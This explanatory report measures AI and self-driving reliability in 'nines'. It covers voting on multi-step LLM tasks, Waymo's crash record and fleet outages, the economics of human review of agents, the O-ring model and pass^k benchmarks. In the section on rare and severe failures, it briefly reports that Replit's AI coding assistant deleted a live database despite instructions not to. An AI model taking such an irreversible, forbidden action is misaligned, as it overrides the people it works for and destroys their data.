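Longer tasks need little more computation per step. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so total computation grows as *s* ln *s*. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one vote larger. But computation grows exponentially with the number of moves that each call handles, because a long sequence of moves is seldom entirely correct. Widely spaced checkpoints require a lot of computation for the same reason.

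The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy was in the prompt, so the model never had to plan. Each move depends only on the previous move and the current position, and has one right answer, so software can compare votes by checking whether they match. The moves are almost equally easy, and the error rate did not rise with the number of disks. In two test runs on 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) similarly found that errors on a version of this puzzle look like accumulated small random slips, the kind that voting removes.

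Few jobs have all these properties. Two good plans for a software project will not match word for word, and a later step may depend on a detail from hundreds of steps before. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not planning. In a smaller experiment, they also let the model propose ways to split up a multiplication problem and vote on which to use. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and 95 percent of the six-digit ones, but multiplication also has a single right answer.

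### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

The method fails on a slightly different puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. They again supplied the strategy, split the task into single moves and required a lead of three votes.

| Pieces in each block | Moves | GPT-5.2, one call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
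|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the voting column, success falls from 100 percent to zero and then rises to 96 percent as the task gets steadily longer. No formula based on average step accuracy could produce that pattern. GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but with 15 pieces it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Adding votes on those moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and because each call handles a single move, no later call can correct the mistake.

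The lookahead method in the last column generates several independent answers for each move. If they disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes among those longer answers. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may detect. The method relies on disagreement to find the hard moves, so it would miss an error that all the answers shared.

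The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that a mixed team could do better here than on the law questions. The team would still need a way to tell which model is right, and a simple majority vote won't work if most members fail at the same move.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting made Gemma3 12B last only marginally longer, even on their running-sum task. They took several answers from the model at each turn and kept the majority answer, using about as many tokens in total as step-by-step thinking would have used. Voting did not bring the model level with a larger one, and spending the tokens on step-by-step thinking helped far more.

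Gemma3 12B was nearly perfect on the first turn, so if its later errors had been random slips, voting should have removed most of them. The small gain from voting suggests that when the model got a turn wrong, most of its answers for that turn tended to be wrong. This may be because all the votes came from the same long conversation, while each call in the million-step experiment started from a short, clean prompt.

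### Training for repeatable success

Training can turn a step that the model usually gets wrong into one it usually gets right, and voting starts to help at that point. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's command-line work, then gave it eight attempts at each task in a benchmark.

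When the model learned from the first 16,000 tokens of each example instead of the first 12,000, its number of successful attempts barely changed, from 111 to 110. But those successes were spread over 26 tasks instead of 29, and the number of tasks it solved only once or twice in eight attempts dropped from 12 to 9. The longer examples made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, although the number of tasks it solved all eight times fell slightly.

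A more selective method worked better. The researchers trained the model on the opening part of every example, and then only on the continuations to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks it solved at least six times out of eight rose from 9 to 14. Six out of eight is still less than one nine, but high enough for repeated attempts to be useful. If attempts were independent, each had a 75 percent chance of success, and a test could recognise a correct result, at least one of two attempts would succeed 94 percent of the time, and at least one of four would succeed 99.6 percent of the time.

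### When does the model itself have to improve?

A system can be designed to reach the reliability its model lacks when the model's most common answer is right at every step, its errors are mostly independent, and the system can compare or test results before they take effect. Bookkeeping entries and small, well-tested software changes often come close to meeting these conditions. A model that is 99% or 99.9% reliable per step may then be enough for very long tasks.

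The model itself has to improve when it misunderstands a step in the same way every time, when nobody can specify in advance what a correct result looks like, or when a single irreversible action matters more than anything the system can check beforehand. In these cases, more copies of the model mostly repeat the error, and a checker built from the same model is likely to approve it. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

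When either voting or better training would work, the choice depends on how much the system will be used. Taking five votes multiplies the cost of every step for as long as the system runs, while better training is a large one-time expense that benefits every user. A bank that processes a billion entries might prefer to pay for a better model, and a laboratory that runs one long calculation might prefer to use voting.

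Designers who want two more nines from voting need a model whose copies repeat no more than 1 percent of each other's errors. They can't confirm this by counting how often the copies agree, because copies can agree on a wrong answer. They have to collect several hundred errors on cases with known answers and run each case again. A model with four nines makes only one error in 10,000 attempts, so collecting that many takes millions of attempts.

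## What have further nines changed in self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems that make millions of attempts while someone counts the failures, if each mile counts as one attempt. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week.

Suppose a person has to take the wheel of a self-driving car or fetch it once every 100 miles, which is two nines of reliability per mile. On a 30-mile daily commute, the car fails every three or four days. At four nines, it fails once every 333 commuting days, or about every 16 months for somebody who works 250 days a year.

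| Success per mile | Nines | Miles per failure | On a 30-mile daily commute | In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | three times a day | 400,000 a week |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | every 3 or 4 days | 40,000 a week |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | every 7 weeks | 4,000 a week |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | every 16 months | 400 a week |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1,000,000 | every 133 years | 4 a week |

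A commuter might be happy with four nines of this kind, but a taxi company would need crews for 400 rescues a week. If its fleet grew tenfold, it would need a fifth nine to keep that number steady.

A mile is as arbitrary a unit as a step. Waymo estimates that on the streets where its taxis drive, human drivers have about 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The difference is half a nine, and much of it presumably comes from the streets rather than the drivers.

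### How many nines do human drivers have?

Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and had 6.18 million police-recorded crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US government's road-safety agency. About 1.68 million of these crashes injured somebody, and another 36,297 killed somebody.

Dividing miles by crashes overstates how safe an individual driver is, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts the crashes and miles of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of vehicles in crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists those numbers for 2024.

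| Type of crash | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle in a crash | Nines per mile, per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 533,000 | 301,000 | 5.5 |
| Injury | 1.96 million | 1.07 million | 6.0 |
| Fatal | 91 million | 59 million | 7.8 |

At these rates, someone who drives 7,500 miles a year will be in a police-reported crash about once in 40 years.

Road safety has improved slowly, measured in nines. NHTSA counted 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1975 and 1.19 in 2024. That is a gain of 0.45 of a nine in 49 years, including whatever seat belts, airbags and emergency medicine contributed. Deaths fell another 6.7 percent in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

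### Why the driver's seat empties late

Software with two or three nines per mile is already useful as driver assistance, because the driver catches most of its mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles, and an attentive driver fails to catch one in 1,000 of them. An uncaught mistake then happens once every 100,000 miles.

If the software then improves to four nines, the driver has nothing to correct for a year at a time and stops paying close attention. If the driver now misses one mistake in ten, a mistake still gets past both of them once in 100,000 miles, because the driver's loss of two nines cancels the software's gain of two.

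The savings also come only once the taxi can run without a driver. A taxi that needs its driver once a month still has to carry the driver every day, so the company pays the same wages at four nines as at two. To match the average American driver, a driverless car needs about 5.5 nines of reliability per mile for avoiding police-reported crashes and 7.8 for avoiding fatal ones.

The company can also gain some of those nines by choosing where its cars drive. Waymo allowed its cars onto freeways in only five of its 13 US operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cities in Waymo's crash comparison also get little snow. If 1 percent of miles caused 90 percent of the failures, avoiding those miles would add a nine without any change to the driving software.

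Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. This is the fail-fast principle that Gray recommended for computers in 1985, which trades availability for correctness.

These arrangements mean the software also has to be good at recognising situations it can't handle. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 miles. If it recognises 99.9 percent of them, stops safely and gets help, it wrongly drives on once in a million miles. Three nines of driving and three nines of noticing trouble thus combine into six nines of safety. But a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will also stop and call for help about 4,000 times a week.

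How much the remote staff do is disputed. Waymo says they give the car extra information in uncommon situations. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, was more sceptical. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them" rather than removing them altogether. He added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, so his remark is weak evidence about how often people step in.

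### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.75 |
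| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.74 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |

Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the benchmark as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's count, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 percent. The estimate for serious injuries is far less certain because it is based on only three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Its interval is 85 to 99 percent, so the gain could be between 0.8 and 2 nines.

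The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, single-vehicle crashes from 72 to 2, and crashes that injured pedestrians from 93 to 7. But rear-end crashes fell only from 169 to 88, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

These front-to-rear crashes include cases where a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. Better software can prevent only some of those, so other people's driving limits how many nines a robotaxi can reach. Waymo found a similar limit when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, but only 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

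Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers support the general picture. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. A follow-up paper found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

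The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, instead counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88 percent lower. Liability depends on who was responsible, which may be why the reduction in injury claims, 1.1 nines, is larger than the reduction in injury crashes.

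### How fair is the comparison?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the official national rate is 0.93 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Measured against the national rate, the advantage is about 28 percent rather than 82 percent.

The national rate is the wrong comparison, though, because it includes freeways and country roads where Waymo's taxis weren't driving. Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such allowance and still show reductions of 82 and 95 percent.

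A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars with fewer safety features. Alcohol-impaired driving accounts for 30 percent of US road deaths, according to NHTSA, but removing all those deaths would improve the human fatality rate by only 0.15 of a nine. In Swiss Re's comparison with drivers of recent car models, self-driving cars still had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

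Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

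Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have two further reservations: the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. At the national rate, human drivers would have between four and five fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality comparison because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one.

Tesla's record is hard to compare with Waymo's. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and by December Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) listed it among the companies racing to expand to more cities. Miles driven with an employee on board reflect the performance of the car and the employee together, so only miles with nobody on board who could intervene are comparable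 with Waymo's 271 million.

### When many cars fail together

A crash rate leaves out most of the ways a robotaxi can fail, such as blocking a junction for twenty minutes. Engineers also count interventions, in which a person takes over or tells the car what to do, but that number depends partly on how cautious the person is. California's Public Utilities Commission counts stoppages, which it defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

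A company can improve one of these numbers while making another worse. If it makes its cars drive less cautiously, they will stop less often but may crash more.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But by late afternoon the cars were sending more requests than the staff could answer promptly, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

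Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves up to about 60 in which someone had to retrieve the car. Not all the stoppages were caused by dark signals, since heavy traffic can also hold a car for two minutes. Requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55.

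A small change in how often cars ask for help can cause such a backlog. If a fleet has 800 cars and its staff can answer 50 requests a minute, they can keep up when each car asks once every half hour, which makes about 27 requests a minute. If each car asks every ten minutes, the staff receive 80 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute. This can happen even if every request is reasonable and every car is driving as safely as before.

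Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power.

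A fault inside the system can also make many cars fail together. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers waited for hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

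An average per mile does not show these events. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck for one hour in every 10,000. If they get stuck independently, the company will rarely have more than one or two to deal with at a time. If they all get stuck in the same hour, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars are blocking roads at once.

Waymo had two more setbacks in November 2026. Several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A few days earlier, a single Waymo car had failed to recognise a police blockade on a San Francisco freeway. Nobody was hurt, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). One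 failure barely changes a rate measured over hundreds of millions of miles, but this one led Waymo to stop all its freeway driving in the United States.

### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy explained the slow progress of self-driving as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He recalled taking a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close.

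A passenger can learn very little from one faultless ride about how many nines a car has. A car with two nines per mile would complete a ten-mile trip without trouble 90 percent of the time, and one with one nine would do so 35 percent of the time. No passenger could notice most of the progress from two nines to the six that human drivers have for injury crashes.

Karpathy gives little evidence that each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" during his five years there, and added that he didn't know the exact number. That is an average of 20 to 30 months per nine, which doesn't show whether the third took as much work as the first.

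If Karpathy is right, the failure rate falls exponentially with effort. Twice the work gives twice the nines. In machine learning, though, error usually falls as a power of the computing power or data that developers put in. In that case

failure rate ∝ effort^(−*a*)

and each nine multiplies the total effort by 10^(1/*a*), which is ten if *a* is 1 and, as in the earlier example of computing power, a hundred if *a* is one half.

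| Nines | Total effort if each nine costs the same | Total effort if *a* = 1 | Total effort if *a* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 6 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Ordinary engineering could produce either pattern. If each fix removes a tenth of the remaining failures, 22 fixes add a nine, and the next nine takes another 22. But if failures have a long tail of increasingly rare causes, each fix removes a smaller share of the remaining failures than the one before. For instance, if the second most common cause is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last.

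Rare faults are also harder to find, because a fault that occurs once in a million miles takes, on average, a million miles of driving to appear. Simulation can shorten the search, but only for situations someone has thought to simulate. Karpathy himself spoke of many "pockets of behavior that need patching", which sounds more like the long tail than equal steps.

Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception, such as understanding what a person waving at the roadside means. That would make the early nines hard and the later ones easier, especially for developers who can start from today's general-purpose models. Karpathy only partly agreed, because those models still make mistakes and have gaps.

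The time between nines isn't enough to determine how much effort each one takes. If *a* is 1 and a company's total effort triples every year, a nine takes about 25 months, which is in the middle of Karpathy's range. The nines would arrive at regular intervals even though each one took ten times as much total effort as the last.

The dates leading up to Waymo's large-scale service fit regular intervals between nines reasonably well. Four nines at 20 to 30 months each take about seven to ten years, which, counted from the 2014 ride, gives a date between 2021 and 2024. Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week by May 2023 and 250,000 by April 2025, according to eWeek. But nobody knows how many nines the 2014 car had, and the result depends on the starting point. The first few nines took decades if the count starts with the self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1986, which Karpathy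 also mentioned.

Waymo's published crash comparisons cover the period since then.

| Driverless miles covered | Date | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | published 2024 | 80% | – |
| 56.7 million | published 2025 | – | 85% |
| 170.7 million | to December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | to March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | to June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

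Between the first row and the last, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes rose from 80 to 82 percent, a gain of 0.05 of a nine, while the number of miles it was based on grew 38-fold. At Karpathy's pace, Waymo would have gained about one nine over that period, and the reduction would have reached 98 percent. Each row includes all the miles before it, but nearly all of the 271 million miles came after the first comparison, so the earlier miles are too few to mask a large improvement.

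The serious-injury column looks more like progress, but it contains very few crashes. Judging by the percentages, there were about two in the first 56.7 million miles and three by December 2025. The rise from 92 to 95 percent since then seems to reflect the same three crashes over more miles. The latest figure may also be slightly too high, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

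As an outside check on an earlier period, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* divided reported incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell at a pace that would roughly halve it over the four years, a gain of 0.3 of a nine, but the trend was not statistically significant. The measure is also rough at best, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

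Crash rates probably understate how much the software improved. Even if Waymo prevented every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, the reduction would rise only to 91 percent. The company also expanded into new cities during these years, and keeping a crash rate steady on unfamiliar streets takes work that doesn't add a nine of reliability.

Even with those allowances, the record fits rising effort per nine better than constant effort. Waymo's first 7 million driverless miles showed an advantage of 0.7 of a nine over human drivers in injury crashes, and the next 264 million hardly added to it. Miles are an imperfect measure of effort, since most of them were ordinary taxi rides, and no public figures show how much engineering went into each nine. Karpathy's rule may still work as a rough guide to how long a nine takes at a company whose resources keep growing, but a company that plans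 the same amount of work for the next nine as for the last will probably need more than it planned.

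## When is an AI system reliable enough to run unattended?

A company deciding whether to take the drivers out of its taxis has the same choice as the owners of most AI agents. It can have a person check each action before it takes effect, or let the system run unattended and pay for its failures. The cheaper option depends on the probability *q* that an action fails, the loss *L* when a failure takes effect, and the cost *r* of one review.

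Suppose that the reviewer catches every failure. With review, each action costs *r*, however unreliable the system is. Without review, it costs *qL* on average. Dropping the review therefore pays when

*q* < *r*/*L*

which means the system needs more than log₁₀(*L*/*r*) nines. If a review costs $1 and a failure costs $1,000, the threshold is 99.9 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent changes nothing, because the owner still needs the reviewer and still pays $1 per action. Going from 99 to 99.99 percent cuts the expected loss from $10 to 10 cents per action, so the owner can do without the reviewer.

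An office agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about 100 times a day at 99 percent reliability and about once a day at 99.99 percent. If each action took a minute to check, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day, enough work for about 21 people on eight-hour days.

| Accuracy | Failures per day | Daily cost, no review | Daily cost, perfect reviewer | Daily cost, reviewer who catches 90% |
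|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 99% | 100 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,100 |

With a perfect reviewer, the fourth nine saves the office $9,000 a day. A fifth would save only another $900, because little loss remains.

Somebody also has to redo the work that the reviewer rejects. If each redo costs $5, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy saves $4,500 a day, even with the same number of reviewers.

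The owner can also lower the reliability required by making failures cheaper. If a limit on refunds reduces the cost of the worst mistake from $1,000 to $100, the office needs only two nines instead of three.

### Human reviewers and human error

The last column of the table is more realistic because it allows for reviewers missing some failures. If a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of failures, dropping the review saves money when *q* < *r*/(*cL*). With *c* at 90 percent, the threshold drops only from 99.9 to 99.89 percent. But the early nines become far more valuable. Going from 90 to 99 percent now saves $90,000 a day, because a tenth of all failures get past the reviewer.

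Swain and Guttmann (1983), in a handbook on human reliability for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that someone checking routine work misses about one error in ten with written material to check against, and one in five without it. They assumed that a second checker misses half of what the first missed, because the two checks are not independent. By these figures, one human checker adds between 0.7 and 1 nine of reliability, and a second adds only 0.3.

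People's error rates in doing the work vary much more. HEART, a method that Williams (1986) developed for engineers who assess risks in places such as power stations, starts from a typical error rate for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | 0.3 |
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 16% | 0.8 |
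| Fairly simple, but done quickly or with little attention | 9% | 1.0 |
| Routine, well practised and quick | 2% | 1.7 |
| Changing a system's settings by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% | 2.5 |
| Completely familiar, done by a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% | 3.4 |

The assessor then multiplies the rate to account for bad conditions, by up to 11 for a shortage of time and up to 17 for an unfamiliar situation. These numbers are rough because they rest partly on expert judgement. Panko, who studies errors in spreadsheets, found a similar pattern in office work, where people leave errors in about 0.5 percent of simple actions such as typing and about 5 percent of complex ones such as writing lines of a program.

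An agent with three nines would make a twentieth as many errors as a person doing quick routine work, but more than twice as many as an expert under the best conditions. On complex tasks, no single person working unchecked comes close to three nines.

An owner might let an agent run unattended once it makes fewer mistakes than the employee who now does the job without review. This is a reasonable test if the employee's error rate is acceptable and the agent's mistakes are no worse. But an agent that passes may still be worth reviewing, because reviewing the employee's work might have saved money too.

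Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. A reviewer who sees one bad action in 10,000 may stop reading closely, just as drivers stop watching the road closely in automated cars that rarely require them to take over. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of failures, the office pays $10,000 a day for reviews that prevent $100 of losses.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they spoil one correct action in 1,000, and each spoiled action does as much harm as a failure by the agent, they cause the equivalent of ten failures a day. The agent with four nines fails only once a day, so reviewing its actions would do more harm than good even if the reviews were free.

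### Rare failures and severe failures

The break-even rule assumes that every failure costs the same. Suppose the agent in the office fails 100 times a day, and 99 of those failures cost $1 each to fix while the other costs $10,000, for a daily loss of $10,099. Eliminating the 99 small failures would take the agent from two nines to four but reduce the loss by only 1 percent. Eliminating the expensive failure instead would reduce the loss by 99 percent but raise the agent's accuracy only from 99 to 99.01 percent.

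*It’s time to be right*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts agents by how often they fail and how serious the failures are. Agents with frequent but minor defects still have a large market, because people don't mind an imperfect summary of an email about a football league. Agents with rare but serious defects are mostly useful to experts who can find and fix them. Everybody can use an agent only if its defects are rare and minor. The essay predicts that defect rates will limit the market for agents more than capabilities will.

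In the middle two cases, an agent that fails once in 100 actions at a cost of $10 per failure and one that fails once in 10,000 at a cost of $1,000 have the same expected loss, 10 cents an action. But the first agent's user sees mistakes every day and learns where to look for them, while the second agent's user may go months without seeing one.

Expected loss can also be the wrong measure. A large bank can treat an annual loss of $1 million as a running cost, whether it comes as one large loss or a thousand small ones. A small firm might survive the small losses but go bankrupt from the large one. That firm would have a good reason to keep a reviewer even where it would drop the review under the break-even rule.

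Safety engineers therefore set stricter targets for worse failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. They recommend a similar approach for agents and mention that an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Their own safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. Deleting a database therefore counts at most four times as much as a trivial slip, although it might do thousands of times as much damage. The severity scale has a ceiling, as percent correct does. The researchers do keep the safety score out of their overall average, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

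### The O-ring model

So far, we have valued each action separately. In many jobs, though, one bad action destroys the value of the good ones around it. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such jobs in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked.

In Kremer's model, a product requires *n* tasks. The quality *q* of the worker on each task is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's mistakes. (In this model *q* measures success, not failure.) Leaving out capital,

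expected output = *nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

where *B* is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. If all the qualities are equal and each mistake destroys the product, the product of the *q*s is the *pⁿ* formula.

Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Suppose an AI system does one of a job's ten tasks and improves from 90 to 99 percent. If people do the other nine at 99 percent, expected output rises from 82 to 90 percent of its maximum. If they do them at 80 percent, it rises only from 12 to 13 percent, so the firm with the more reliable workers gains about seven times as much from the same improvement.

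Kremer used this to explain why firms tend to hire workers of similar skill and why small differences in skill can produce large differences in pay. By the same logic, the most careful firms should pay the most for reliable AI and be the slowest to accept an unreliable system.

In mathematical research, one error can undermine other work that depends on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

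Gans and Goldfarb (2026) applied the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* and added the assumption that workers have a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how good a machine must be to take over the next.

For example, suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, and doubling the time spent on a task halves its error rate. If the worker gets each task wrong 2 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 82 percent of the time.

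If an AI system takes over one of a worker's ten tasks, the worker has more time for the other nine, and the worker's error rate on each drops to 1.8 percent. The job then succeeds as often as before even if the AI gets its task right only 96.2 percent of the time, which is less often than the worker did. Once the AI does nine of the tasks, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last one and gets it wrong only 0.2 percent of the time. To take over that task without making the job fail more often, the AI would need to get it right 99.8 percent of the time.

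An AI system can therefore be good enough to help with a job long before it is good enough to do the job alone. The example assumes that the worker spends the spare time on the remaining tasks. It also ignores wages, and a firm might accept somewhat worse work to avoid paying them.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that runs unattended usually has to do the same job repeatedly. Agent benchmarks measure success over repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^*k* with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

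For a task with success probability *p* and independent attempts,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

pass^*k* = *pᵏ*

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. To estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs, researchers count the groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, there are ten possible pairs of runs, and six of them contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60 percent.

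If a perfect reviewer can pick out a good attempt, the right measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Without a reviewer, the owner needs pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent needs a 97.7 percent success rate per night to have an even chance of getting through a month of nightly runs without a failure, and a 99.65 percent rate to have a 90 percent chance.

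The steady and erratic agents from the start of this report both succeed 90 percent of the time, but their pass^8 scores differ. The steady agent, which always fails the same task out of ten, scores 90 percent, while the erratic one scores 43 percent. On pass@8, the erratic agent looks better, with practically 100 percent against the steady agent's 90.

### The Princeton reliability evaluation

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more reliable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

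Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions. They reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and altered the format of the data. They also asked the agents how confident they were after each task. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- consistency, which covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources
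- robustness, which covers how much accuracy the agent loses when conditions change
- predictability, which covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so they vary more from run to run. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions.

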